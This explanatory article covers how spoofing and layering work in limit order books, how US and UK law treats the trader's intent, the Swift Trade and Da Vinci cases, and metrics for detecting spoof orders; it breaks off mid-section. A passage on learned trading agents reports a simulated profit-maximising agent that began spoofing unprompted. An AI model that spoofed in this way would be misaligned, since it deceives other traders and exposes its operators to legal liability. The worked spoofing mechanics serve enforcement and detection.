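# Proving manipulative intent when trading decisions are made by algorithms

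## Order books, spoofing and layering

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places an order intending to cancel it before it trades, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders, often at successive prices. Both depend on electronic exchanges that display waiting orders to everyone. They are hard to prove because traders routinely cancel orders in the ordinary course of business, so the case usually depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. US law has explicitly prohibited spoofing in futures markets since 2010, and it makes the intent to cancel part of the definition. Because computers now carry out nearly all trading on stock and futures exchanges, a prosecutor often has to look for that intent in the behaviour of a program and in the people behind it.

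### How an order book works

*Limit Order Books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers. The order book is the exchange's live list of unfilled orders, in which buy orders are called bids and sell orders are called offers. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept, and it joins the book if nobody will meet that price. A market order trades immediately against the best orders already in the book. The highest bid and the lowest offer form the touch, and the gap between them is the spread.

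Exchanges usually fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. A bid one step below the best bid cannot trade until sellers have filled every higher bid and every earlier bid at the same price. Some futures markets instead share each incoming order among all traders at the best price, in proportion to the size of their orders. Gould and colleagues point out that this gives traders a reason to post larger orders than they want to fill, which matters when a prosecutor offers the size of an order as evidence.

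A trader can cancel any untraded part of a limit order at any time. Until then, the trader must honor the order if anyone accepts it, so a waiting order resembles a free option given to the whole market. The resulting risk of an unwanted trade is a danger to spoofers and also the main reason honest traders cancel orders.

Large visible orders move prices because other traders treat them as information. Many exchanges therefore offer iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, so a trader can buy a large amount without revealing the full order. When the visible part trades, another slice appears, often at the back of the queue for that price. Iceberg orders are lawful and common.

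### A spoofing cycle in numbers

A hypothetical futures contract covers 100 units of a commodity, and its price moves in steps of $0.10, so each step is worth $10 per contract. A trader holds ten contracts and would like to sell them at $100.10. The best bid is $100.00 and the best offer is $100.20, so she could sell immediately only at $100.00.

She first offers ten contracts at $100.10, which makes hers the best offer. Then she bids for 200 contracts at $99.90, one price level below the best bid. The book changes as follows:

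| Price | Side | Contracts at the start | Contracts after both her orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.30 | Offer | 60 | 60 |
| $100.20 | Offer | 40 | 40 |
| $100.10 | Offer | 0 | 10 (all hers) |
| $100.00 | Bid | 30 | 30 |
| $99.90 | Bid | 40 | 240 (200 hers) |
| $99.80 | Bid | 40 | 40 |

Before the large bid arrived, the three best prices on each side held 110 contracts. The bid raises the total on the buy side to 310, and the buyers' share of the visible volume from 50% to 74%. Other traders, many of them using programs that react within milliseconds, take this as a sign that the price is about to rise. One who had been waiting to buy at $100.00 decides not to risk missing the move and pays $100.10 for the ten contracts that the large bidder is selling. The large bidder then cancels her bid for 200.

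Her gain, compared with selling at once, is $0.10 × 100 units × 10 contracts, or $100. If the ten contracts had been the visible part of a fifty-contract iceberg order, and all of it had sold, the gain would have been $500. These figures may overstate what she gained from the large bid, because the small order might eventually have sold at $100.10 anyway, in which case the bid only made the sale faster. A buyer can do the reverse, with a small bid and large offers, as in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025), a US appeals court opinion upholding the convictions of three precious metals traders. The gain per cycle is small, so spoofers repeat it. *Spoofing and Layering* (Mark, 2019), a legal survey, mentions one enforcement action over more than 325,000 layered transactions involving more than eight million orders.

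Neutral names are useful because no one can yet say why a trader placed a given order. The bid for 200 is the suspect order, the small sale is the opposite-side order, and the full sequence from placement through fill to cancellation is one instance.

The suspect order sits behind the touch, where it is less conspicuous, because it is also less likely to be filled there. Seventy contracts are ahead of hers, 30 at $100.00 and 40 that reached $99.90 earlier, and a seller would have to get through all of them first. If her bid were then filled, she would own 200 contracts she had no use for, and each further step down in the price would cost her $2,000, twenty times what the cycle earned. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off in which spoofers move away from the best price until they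 have cut the chance of a fill as far as they can while keeping most of the effect on the price.

A standard measure of pressure in the order book is the imbalance at the touch, (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*), where *B* is the volume at the best bid and *A* the volume at the best offer. In the example, it is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5 both before and after the suspect order arrives, because that order sits one step below the touch. A measure that reflects the order has to add up volume across several price levels, as the 50% and 74% above do, and give each level a weight. Earlier work that Fabre and Challet review found that these weights do not always shrink with distance from the touch, and that an order placed well back may move the price more than a nearer one.

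Layering splits the suspect order into several smaller ones. The trader places four bids for 50 contracts each, at $99.90, $99.80, $99.70 and $99.60, instead of one bid for 200. Trading on the large futures exchanges is anonymous, so the four bids could pass for four separate buyers, and none looks unusually large. Only 50 contracts now stand at $99.90, where her bids are most likely to be filled. However, the signal is weaker to anyone watching just the three best prices, where the buyers' share rises to 66% instead of 74%. Once her small sell order has been filled, she cancels all four bids.

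### Why a cancellation proves little

Most orders on modern exchanges never trade. In 2013, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* that between 3 and 4% of displayed order volume in company stocks ended in a trade. For exchange-traded products, such as index funds, the share was about 0.2%. According to *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*, traders cancelled only 5% of orders in 1990, compared with more than 94% in the paper's 2018 data.

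In the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* data for the 100 largest US stocks in the last quarter of 2025, 57% of cancellations came within a tenth of a second of the order's placement, and 76% within one second. But 53% of completed trades also came within one second, so a short life does not show that an order was false.

Figures for futures, where most spoofing cases have arisen, are poorer. Coscia (2018), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, quotes a statement in the trial record that many high-frequency firms, which trade by computer at very high speed, cancel 90% or more of their orders. Coscia was a convicted spoofer asking the Supreme Court to hear his case, so he had every reason to make cancelling look normal. Mark cites a lower estimate of more than half for futures markets as a whole. Either figure is enough for the point at issue.

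Traders cancel so many orders mainly because prices move while waiting orders stay at their original price. A market maker is a firm that quotes a bid and an offer together and hopes to earn the spread between them. When news arrives, its old quotes become too generous, and a faster trader will take them unless the firm withdraws them first. According to exchange data reported in the Coscia petition, the price of gold futures once changed 89 times in one second. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) describes the underlying conflict between three things a trader wants from an order, which are a high chance of filling, a good price, and a trade that still looks good after the fill. These aims generally conflict because, for example, an order may fill easily when the market is about to move past its price.

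High-frequency traders have the most to gain from cancelling orders before they execute. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) compared how long cancelled orders lasted in Chinese data. In the largest of its five size groups, cancelled orders that met its marker for active high-frequency quoting lasted a median of 3 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for other cancelled orders.

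Some lawful order types have cancellation built in. A fill-or-kill order cancels itself unless it trades in full immediately. A partial-fill order cancels its remainder once a set portion has traded. Traders also send tiny "ping" orders across many prices to find hidden iceberg orders, and expect to cancel most of the pings.

### The same record from an honest market maker

Suppose now that the orders in the example came from a market maker. The firm holds ten more contracts than it wants, so it undercuts the other sellers and offers ten at $100.10. It also bids for 200 at $99.90, because it thinks the contract is worth about $100.05 and would gladly buy in bulk at a discount from a seller in a hurry. Somebody buys the ten. The purchase is a slight sign that demand may be rising, so the firm's program cancels the bid for 200 to work out a new one.

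| Seconds | Entry in the exchange's record | The spoofer's reason | The market maker's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Offer 10 at $100.10 | To sell above the best bid | To shed unwanted contracts |
| 0.4 | Bid for 200 at $99.90 | To suggest heavy demand | To buy cheaply if a large seller appears |
| 1.3 | The 10 contracts sell | The aim of the exercise | An ordinary sale |
| 1.4 | Cancel the bid for 200 | It has done its work | Its price is out of date |

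The second column is identical for both traders. They differ in how they would have reacted to a fill that never happened. If a large seller had arrived after one second and traded down through $99.90, the market maker would have got the bargain it was bidding for, while the spoofer would have been stuck with 200 contracts. What each trader does next may help a little to tell them apart. A market maker will normally post a fresh bid, but its program may also stand aside until the price settles, and a spoofer can post a fresh bid too.

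A cancellation timed to a fill may not be suspicious in itself. *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets* (Degryse, De Winne and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual trading firms in 91 European stocks, across four exchanges per stock, during May 2013. Firms posted similar orders on several exchanges at once, intending to fill only one, and when one traded they immediately cancelled the others. On average, those cancellations came to 59% of the quantity just traded. This looks like ordinary market making, even though the firms placed orders they expected to cancel. The parallel with spoofing is not exact, because the duplicates were all on the same side of the market, whereas a suspect order is on the opposite side from the order that fills.

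An order's effect on the price does not show whether the trader intended to manipulate it. Fabre and Challet applied their model to several days of orders on cryptocurrency markets and estimated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. This estimate describes only what the orders were capable of. A visible order to buy 200 contracts will also push the price up when the trader honestly wants to buy them.

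### Hand-written algorithms and learned trading agents

The discussion so far applies whether a person or a program placed the orders, but if a program did, it matters how the program acquired its behaviour. A hand-written algorithm follows rules that a person specified, such as cancelling the large order if the small one fills. Michael Coscia, the petitioner above, commissioned such a program, which placed small and large orders on opposite sides of the market.

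A learned trading agent gets its behaviour from training, so nobody needs to write a rule about when it should cancel orders. It may be a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which acts on written instructions. Or its developers may have used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as trading profit. The trained market maker in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cancelled up to 56% of the limit-order volume it placed in a simulated market. That figure alone does not show whether it was spoofing, just as cancellation rates alone do not show this for human firms. But training can also produce spoofing. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader, built only to maximise profit, that began spoofing without being prompted to.

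An investigator can look for the purpose of a hand-written algorithm in its rules and in the instructions given to its programmer. A learned trading agent may spoof without any rule or request to do so, having been instructed only to make money, so showing that it spoofs is not enough to show that any person meant it to.

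## What US and UK law requires to be proved

How much an authority must prove about a trader's purpose depends on the law it uses. US law defines spoofing in futures markets by the trader's intent to cancel the order. The main civil prohibition in the UK covers orders that give a false or misleading impression, and the regulator does not have to show that the trader set out to manipulate the market. It may still have to show that the trader did not really want the order to be filled, a requirement that British judges have described in ways that are hard to reconcile.

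Two US regulators bring civil cases, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. Only the Department of Justice can prosecute federal crimes. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the Financial Services Authority in 2013, can bring both civil cases and criminal prosecutions. In a civil case, the authority must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. US lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and UK lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

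| Route | State of mind | Standard of proof | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: spoofing ban, Commodity Exchange Act | Intent to cancel the order before it trades | Civil or criminal | CFTC; Department of Justice |
| US: CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Civil | CFTC |
| US: commodities fraud and wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Criminal | Department of Justice |
| US: Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Civil or criminal | SEC; Department of Justice |
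| US: Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness | Civil or criminal | SEC; Department of Justice |
| UK: Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 118(5), until July 2016 | No intent to manipulate, but the trader's real intention may decide whether the impression was false | Civil | FCA |
| UK: Market Abuse Regulation, Articles 12 and 15, from July 2016 | As for section 118(5) | Civil | FCA |
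| UK: Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 | Intent to create the impression, plus a further mental element | Criminal | FCA; public prosecutors |

Recklessness here means consciously or grossly disregarding a risk, which falls short of intending the result. US lawyers use the word scienter for whatever guilty state of mind an offence requires.

### The US ban on spoofing

Congress added the ban on spoofing to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010, at 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C). It defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...", which Coscia later challenged, unsuccessfully, as too vague. The same paragraph of the Act prohibits buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, whatever the reason. It also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange works out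 the settlement price. Congress therefore had recklessness in mind when it drafted the paragraph, but left it out of the definition of spoofing.

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), which explained how the regulator would apply the spoofing ban, interpreted it as requiring intent "beyond recklessness". It described recklessness as conduct so careless that the person responsible can hardly have failed to realise what they were doing. Suppose a firm launches a trading program without testing it, and the program sends out large bids and cancels them all. The firm may well have been reckless, but on the CFTC's interpretation it was not spoofing unless somebody intended the cancellations.

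The ban does not require an intent to manipulate. Industry groups had asked the CFTC to add this requirement, arguing that the ban would otherwise catch honest practices that look the same from outside. The CFTC refused, on the grounds that Congress had dealt with manipulation in a separate section and had not mentioned it in this one. In the earlier example of the trader who bid for 200 contracts at $99.90, a prosecutor would have to prove only that she meant to cancel the bid before it traded. Her sale of ten contracts on the other side and her profit on it are evidence of that intent, but not elements of the offence.

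Commenters also asked for exemptions. The energy company BG Americas wanted the CFTC to treat any order as legitimate if the market could have accepted it, even briefly. This would have exempted most spoofing, since a spoofer's orders must be open to acceptance to look real. Others wanted to exempt partly filled orders, pointing out that traders sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and then cancel the rest. The CFTC agreed that cancelling the remainder in good faith is lawful, but it would not exempt every partly filled order, because a trader may have meant to cancel the whole order and been too slow.

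Many honest traders expect to cancel most of their orders, so the difference between expecting to cancel and intending to cancel matters. The CFTC therefore excluded from spoofing any cancellation that is part of a "legitimate, good-faith attempt to consummate a trade". Under this approach, a market maker whose quotes rarely fill is safe if it would have been content to trade at the price it quoted. The tiny "ping" orders that traders use to find iceberg orders are harder to classify, because they result in trades when they succeed.

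According to the CFTC, a single instance of trading can break the law if the trader had the prohibited intent, but the agency said it would look at the person's pattern of trading, how often the orders filled and market conditions at the time. Its examples of spoofing include creating a false appearance of depth in the order book and pushing the price artificially up or down. They also include overloading an exchange's quotation system and delaying other people's trades, neither of which depends on misleading anyone about supply or demand.

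The ban has a criminal side too. Anyone who knowingly breaks it commits a felony, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

### Fraud and manipulation charges in the US

Some conduct that falls outside the spoofing ban may still break CFTC Rule 180.1, which the regulator adopted in 2011 under its separate power against manipulation. The rule prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in connection with futures, swaps or commodities. Recklessness can therefore be enough, but the CFTC must also prove manipulation or deception, which the spoofing ban does not require. For the untested program, the CFTC would need to show that the bids were deceptive and that the people who launched the program at least recklessly disregarded the danger.

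Congress has not specifically banned spoofing in shares, so the SEC relies on older, more general provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or moves its price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Recklessness does not satisfy this purpose requirement. Section 10(b), which the SEC applies through Rule 10b-5, prohibits manipulative and deceptive devices more broadly, and appeals courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient.

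The CFTC cites decisions from two appeals courts that define this recklessness slightly differently. In *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), it was enough that the danger of misleading buyers or sellers was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. *SEC v. Platforms Wireless* (2010) required an inquiry into the defendant's actual state of mind. An obvious danger would be good evidence under either approach, but a defendant who convinced the court that he had not noticed it would have a better chance under the 2010 decision. For a criminal conviction under the Securities Exchange Act, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful.

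Federal prosecutors often add charges of commodities fraud (18 U.S.C. 1348) or wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343). Both require a scheme to defraud and an intent to defraud, and neither statute mentions spoofing. Wire fraud also requires a communication across state or national borders, which an electronic order usually involves. The maximum sentence is 25 years for commodities fraud and at least 20 for wire fraud, both longer than for spoofing itself.

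The main legal dispute over these charges is whether an order can be a lie. Prosecutors argue that placing an order implies a willingness to trade, and that a secret plan to cancel makes that implication false. Defendants reply that the order was real because anyone could have accepted it, and that they made no statement about their plans. The appeals court in *United States v. Smith* upheld fraud convictions against spoofers. The argument that the order was real also seems weak on its merits, because a trader can mislead people with an order they could technically accept by placing it where it is unlikely to trade and planning to withdraw it if it comes close.

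### The UK civil test

Until July 2016, section 118(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defined market abuse to include orders which "give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading impression" of supply, demand or price. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation then replaced it, and the UK kept that Regulation in domestic law after leaving the EU. Article 15 of the Regulation prohibits market manipulation and attempted manipulation. Article 12 defines manipulation in nearly the same terms as section 118(5), with "signals" in place of "impression". The Upper Tribunal (2025), in a case about three bond futures traders who placed orders before and after the change, treated the essential ingredient as the same under both.

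Article 12 expressly covers placing, changing or cancelling orders by electronic means, "such as algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies". This counts as manipulation if it has a prohibited effect, such as giving a misleading signal, and produces that effect in one of several listed ways, which include making it harder for other people to identify genuine orders. The passage does not require that a programmer or trader intended the effect, but it leaves open what makes an order genuine.

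Supplementary EU rules list signs that a regulator should consider, such as how far an order changes the visible order book before the trader removes it. They also describe layering and spoofing, and call the orders that the trader later removes "orders with no intention to be executed". This wording reintroduces intent into a test that the Regulation otherwise bases on effects.

Under Article 12, a trader who gave a misleading signal has a defence only if they prove both that their reasons were legitimate and that their conduct followed an accepted market practice. The usual description of this as a defence of "legitimate reasons" omits the second requirement. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015), the High Court settled what "accepted" meant under section 118(5), which contained a similar exception. Mr Justice Snowden held that the FCA must have approved the practice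 through a formal procedure, and he declined to follow an earlier tribunal that had been willing to decide for itself whether a practice was accepted.

An honest market maker who cancels a large bid because its price is out of date has a good reason, but that is not enough to protect her if the FCA has never formally accepted the practice. Her protection is that the bid gave no false signal, because she would have bought at that price.

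The criminal law demands more. Under section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant created a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value, and intended to create that impression. The prosecutor must then prove one of two further things:

- The defendant intended the impression to induce someone to trade, or to refrain from trading.
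- The defendant knew that the impression was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and either intended a gain or loss to result or was aware that one was likely.

A defendant accused of inducing others to trade can avoid conviction by showing that they reasonably believed the impression they were creating would not be false. Recklessness therefore matters in the offence, but only as to whether an impression the defendant deliberately created was false.

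### Swift Trade: orders that a computer passed on

The Court of Appeal's *7722656 Canada Inc & Anor v The Financial Conduct Authority & Ors* (2013) is better known as Swift Trade, the firm's earlier name. Between January 2007 and January 2008, people in several countries used this Canadian firm's facilities to trade contracts for differences on London-listed shares. A contract for differences pays out the change in a share's price, so a trader can bet on the share without buying it.

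The banks Merrill Lynch and, later, Penson sold these contracts. Whenever a Swift Trade dealer ordered a contract, the bank's computer automatically ordered the same number of actual shares on the London Stock Exchange to protect the bank from loss. If the dealer cancelled, the computer cancelled the share order. The dealers could watch this happen in the exchange's order book, and so could place and remove large share orders without sending any themselves.

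The regulator fined Swift Trade £8 million for layering. The firm challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal in *7722656 Canada INC formerly Swift Trade and Peter Beck*. It argued that it had traded only derivatives, that the banks had placed the share orders, and that the dealers were independent customers whom it did not control. It argued in the alternative that this was ordinary high-volume day trading, visible to everyone. The tribunal rejected these arguments. It found that the banks had "performed a purely mechanical function", and that emails showed the dealers following a strategy which Swift Trade had devised and encouraged. It also found that the trading was deliberate and that the firm's managers knew it was not legitimate.

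On appeal, Swift Trade mainly argued that section 118 did not cover contracts for differences. According to the FCA's summary, the court held that a firm is responsible for matching share orders if it knows its own orders will automatically produce them. Swift Trade also argued that it no longer existed, because its owners had dissolved it before the regulator issued its decision. The judges rejected that argument by two to one, relying on Canadian law.

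The case established that an automatic step between a trader's decision and the exchange is not a defence. It is weaker authority on intent because the tribunal had found deliberate manipulation, so the court did not have to decide whether a firm could be liable without intent.

### Da Vinci Invest: liability without a mental element

Three Hungarian traders, Szabolcs Banya, Gyorgy Brad and Tamas Pornye, traded through Swift Trade until it suspended their accounts in July 2007 over suspected layering. In 2010 they began trading for Da Vinci Invest, a fund manager, which supplied the capital in return for half the profits. They again used contracts for differences, this time through Goldman Sachs, and made gross profits of about £673,000 between August and December. Goldman Sachs and BATS, a share trading platform, both reported suspicions to the regulator, and Goldman Sachs then cut off the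 traders' access. In 2011 Banya and Pornye resumed trading through another broker, for a sister company of Da Vinci and for Mineworld, a Seychelles company that the three traders owned. The regulator obtained an injunction that July.

The High Court judgment describes an episode of about seven minutes on 6 December 2010, when Brad was trading shares of Aquarius Platinum. He offered four lots of 100 shares at successively lower prices, each a new best offer, and more than 30,000 shares slightly above the best offer. He cancelled all of these orders before any traded. Meanwhile the price fell, and he bought 2,767 shares on a different platform at a higher price than he was asking for his own. He placed more sell orders and bought more shares. He then placed buy orders for 62,726 shares, and when the price had risen he sold 12,812 at a profit.

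To find out whether this was typical, an investigator identified every burst of trading with at least 75 orders. He found 766 in 2010 and 1,096 in 2011, and analysed a largely random sample of 27 of them. In the sample, the traders cancelled about eight large orders for every one they executed, but only one small order for every three they executed. A statistician told the court that he was 95% confident that more than 90% of all the bursts were of the same kind.

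The traders said that a computer algorithm had generated their trading signals. When the regulator obtained an order for a copy, they said they had downloaded the program from the internet and deleted it in July 2011, in what Pornye called "a frightened reaction" to the investigation. Snowden reasoned that one algorithm would be expected to trade consistently, so the traders' claim made the sample more likely to be representative. He also counted the deletion against them.

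Their expert first suggested that they had been making a market, but later conceded that they had not. They had built up orders on one side of the book and then the other, rather than quoting on both sides at once. They also repeatedly traded with themselves and offered to sell shares on one platform for less than they were paying on another. Snowden saw no legitimate economic sense in that. He inferred that they had never wanted to trade as their orders indicated.

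Even so, he had already held that market abuse does not require any particular state of mind. He relied on the wording of section 118. "Behaviour" includes any action or inaction, "effecting" orders is an outward act, and whether an impression is likely to mislead depends on how others will perceive it. He also relied on *Winterflood v FSA* (2010), where the Court of Appeal had called the test "wholly objective". For similar reasons, the regulator did not need to produce a witness who had been misled.

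This objective approach made it much easier to hold the company liable. Da Vinci argued that its traders' conduct was not its own unless its directors had ordered or known about it. Snowden instead applied the ordinary law of agency and treated the traders' behaviour as the company's because they were acting on its behalf. He pointed out that managers would otherwise do best to pay as little attention as possible to their traders or "automated trading systems". His reasoning extends to computer programs that employees design or operate, although no one in the case was trying to hold a company liable for a program whose purpose nobody knew.

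State of mind did matter to the penalty, which a defendant could avoid by proving that it reasonably believed the behaviour was not market abuse or that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Da Vinci's managers had checked little beyond the traders' profits, losses and trading limits. Snowden held that a reasonable belief requires some thought about whether the conduct is lawful, so a company cannot rely on simple ignorance. He found the company reckless, but did not find that the managing director had suspected manipulation and ignored it.

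Da Vinci's lawyer also argued at first for the criminal standard of proof because the allegations were so serious. Snowden applied the civil standard, which requires an allegation to be more likely true than not, however serious it is. An inherently unlikely allegation may need stronger evidence to meet that standard. He imposed penalties of £5 million on Mineworld, £1.46 million on Da Vinci, £410,000 each on Banya and Pornye, and £290,000 on Brad. The FCA put the total at £7.57 million and the number of shares affected at 186.

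### What makes a signal false

If market abuse requires no state of mind, the law has no obvious way to separate a spoofer from an honest trader whose orders look identical. Mr Justice Andrew Baker addressed this problem in *Burford Capital v London Stock Exchange* (2020), brought by a company that suspected traders of driving down its share price. The Upper Tribunal quoted his answer at length in 2025 and adopted it.

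Baker imagined two sellers who each offer shares at £10 and then withdraw the offer. One wanted to sell at £10, found no buyer and was unwilling to take less. The other never wanted to sell and made the offer to start a fall in the price. Their conduct looks identical, so a test based only on conduct would find both guilty or both innocent. Baker thought it plain that only the second seller was guilty, because only his offer misrepresented his intentions.

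The tribunal therefore treated the signal an order gave, or was likely to give, as an objective question about how the market would understand it. Whether that signal was false or misleading, it said, "may" involve a subjective question about what the trader intended. The word "may" allows for kinds of manipulation that do not depend on intent. Someone who secretly buys shares from himself creates a false appearance of trading between two parties whatever he intends, but an order to buy 200 contracts is false only if the person who placed it does not want them.

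Baker disagreed with an expert witness who had claimed that repeatedly placing and cancelling orders within a very short time was strong evidence of manipulation. A trader trying to sell a large holding at the best average price might do the same thing while wanting every order to trade. The expert's reasoning supported, at most, a narrower claim about short sellers (traders who profit when a price falls) repeatedly placing and cancelling orders above the best offer.

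The authorities agree that the regulator does not have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate or realised the signal was false. Baker said explicitly that the absence of either is no defence for a seller who never intended to sell. The authorities differ over whether a court needs to consider the trader's state of mind at all. Snowden's statement that no mental element is required and the Court of Appeal's phrase "wholly objective" both suggest that it does not.

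Baker reconciled them by looking at what Snowden had decided. Snowden found that the traders' orders gave an impression of extra supply or demand. He separately inferred that this impression was false, and explained that the traders' purpose was not to buy or sell as the orders indicated. His conclusion therefore rested on a finding about intention, despite his general statement of the law. *Winterflood* is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because it concerned an earlier version of section 118 and a scheme to push up a share price, not orders that traders planned to cancel.

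This reconciliation is persuasive for spoofing, and any other interpretation would make it difficult to acquit an honest market maker. It also brings UK law closer to US law. The FCA does not have to prove specific intent to cancel, as US law requires, but in a disputed case it will usually have to prove that the trader did not want the order to be executed, which is close to the same thing. Both countries also use the same standard of proof in civil cases, and a higher one only in criminal cases.

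The FCA must prove more to ban someone from the industry for dishonesty than to establish market abuse, which does not require dishonesty. To decide whether a person was dishonest, a court first establishes what he actually knew or believed, then judges his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. He need not have recognised that his conduct was dishonest by those standards. The Upper Tribunal found the three bond futures traders dishonest because they had manipulated the market deliberately. Shortly before the hearing, the FCA had suggested that the tribunal might need to consider recklessness if it found market abuse without dishonesty. The traders objected that the FCA had never accused them of recklessness. The tribunal did not decide the point because it had found them dishonest.

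## Measuring a trader's order flow

Courts rarely have a record of what a trader was thinking when she placed an order, but they have the exchange's record of what she did, often thousands of times. To use that record as evidence of purpose, an investigator links orders to one trader, defines what counts as an instance of the suspected conduct, computes measures of those instances, compares them with other trading and tests innocent explanations. A poor choice at any of these steps can make an honest trader look like a spoofer or hide a real spoofer.

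### From messages to instances

The private version of an exchange's data feed identifies traders, whose names the public version leaves out. Judge Amy St. Eve explained in her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2016) that the private data in the CFTC's case against the futures trader Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading, listed every order, cancellation and trade, with a code for the person responsible.

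Outsiders have to guess who placed each order. Citadel, a trading firm that complained about Oystacher before it knew his name, suspected a single trader because large cancellations and trades on the other side of the market came milliseconds apart. Even identifying codes can mislead, since one person may trade through several accounts. An investigator who misses an account may find the suspect orders but not the orders they helped to fill.

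The definition of an instance needs a minimum size, a time window and usually a condition on price. An investigator might count every order for at least 100 contracts that a trader cancelled within one second of a fill on the opposite side. A ten-second window would catch more spoofing but also more coincidences.

### Eight measures

| Measure | Formula | What it may suggest | Innocent behaviour that also produces it |
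|---|---|---|---|
| Fill rate by order size | Contracts filled ÷ contracts placed, for large and small orders separately | The trader wants only the small orders to trade | Offering to trade in bulk only at a bargain price |
| Time to cancellation | Time of cancellation − time of placement | The order lasts just long enough for others to react | Updating quotes in a fast market |
| Fill-to-cancellation delay | Time the suspect order ends − time the opposite-side order fills | The suspect order has done its work | Repricing after a trade |
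| Distance from the touch | Bids: (best bid − order price) ÷ price step. Offers: (order price − best offer) ÷ price step | The trader wants others to see the order but not reach it | Waiting for a better price |
| Size ratio | Displayed size of the suspect order ÷ displayed size of the opposite-side order | The trader exaggerates interest on one side | Wanting to buy more at a low price than to sell at a high one |
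| Book imbalance | (*B* − *A*) ÷ (*B* + *A*), where *B* and *A* are the contracts displayed at the best few bid and offer prices | The order changes the apparent balance of supply and demand | Any large visible order |
| Order-to-trade ratio | Orders placed ÷ orders that trade at least in part | Most of the orders have some purpose other than trading | High-speed market making |
| Use of icebergs | Contracts hidden ÷ contracts placed, for each side separately | The trader hides what she wants to trade and displays what she does not | Displaying an order in full to keep its place in the queue |

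The order-to-trade ratio is probably the weakest of these, because lawful high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders.

The invented data below cover eight orders from one trader in the same futures contract as the earlier examples. The first pair is the spoofing cycle already described. Times are in seconds.

| Pair | Order | Placed | Contracts | Filled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
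| 1 | Small offer | 0.0 | 10 | 10 | Filled at 1.3 |
| 1 | Large bid | 0.4 | 200 | 0 | Cancelled at 1.4 |
| 2 | Small bid, an iceberg showing 10 | 60.0 | 50 | 50 | Filled at 61.1 |
| 2 | Large offer | 60.3 | 180 | 0 | Cancelled at 61.2 |
| 3 | Small offer | 300.0 | 20 | 20 | Filled at 301.5 |
| 3 | Large bid | 300.5 | 220 | 0 | Cancelled at 301.7 |
| 4 | Small bid | 500.0 | 20 | 0 | Cancelled at 530.0 |
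| 4 | Large offer | 500.5 | 200 | 40 | Cancelled at 512.0 |

Of the 800 contracts in the large orders, 40 traded, a fill rate of 5%, compared with 80% for the small orders. Counting orders with any fill, instead of contracts, gives 25% for the large orders and 75% for the small ones, a much smaller gap. The two measures are easy to mix up. Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*, a consultancy's review of recent cases, describes a 2025 CFTC action in which a trader received fills on about 88% of his genuine orders but on only about 2% of the contracts in his spoof orders. The first figure counts orders and the second counts contracts, so the gap may be smaller when both are measured the same way.

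The large orders lasted 1.0, 0.9, 1.2 and 11.5 seconds. The median was 1.1 seconds, but the 11.5-second order raised the mean to 3.65. In the first three pairs, she cancelled the large order 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the small one filled. The fourth pair has no such delay because its small order never filled.

Suppose the large orders stood one, two, one and zero price steps behind the best price. They were 20, 18, 11 and 10 times the displayed size of the small orders, but the second ratio would fall to 3.6 if the iceberg's full size were used. In the first pair, the imbalance across the three best prices on each side rose from 0 to 0.48 when the large bid arrived. She hid 40 of the 100 contracts in her small orders and none of the 800 in her large ones. Four of her eight orders traded, giving an order-to-trade ratio of only 2, so a surveillance program that relied on this ratio would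 have missed her.

The fourth pair can support either side. Her large offer stayed in the book while the small bid was unfilled, which suggests that fills were prompting her other cancellations. But the offer was at the best offer price for more than eleven seconds and sold 40 contracts, which is some evidence that she was willing to trade it.

### Comparison groups and innocent explanations

A fill rate of 5% means little until the investigator knows what is normal. He can compare the trader with everyone in the market, with traders who have a similar business, or with her own orders at other times. Comparing her with everyone is misleading if most accounts belong to people who trade occasionally and slowly. Her own orders are placed with the same speed and software, but she may legitimately use large and small orders for different purposes. A narrow group of similar traders is usually best,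 though if several of them are undetected spoofers, spoofing will look normal.

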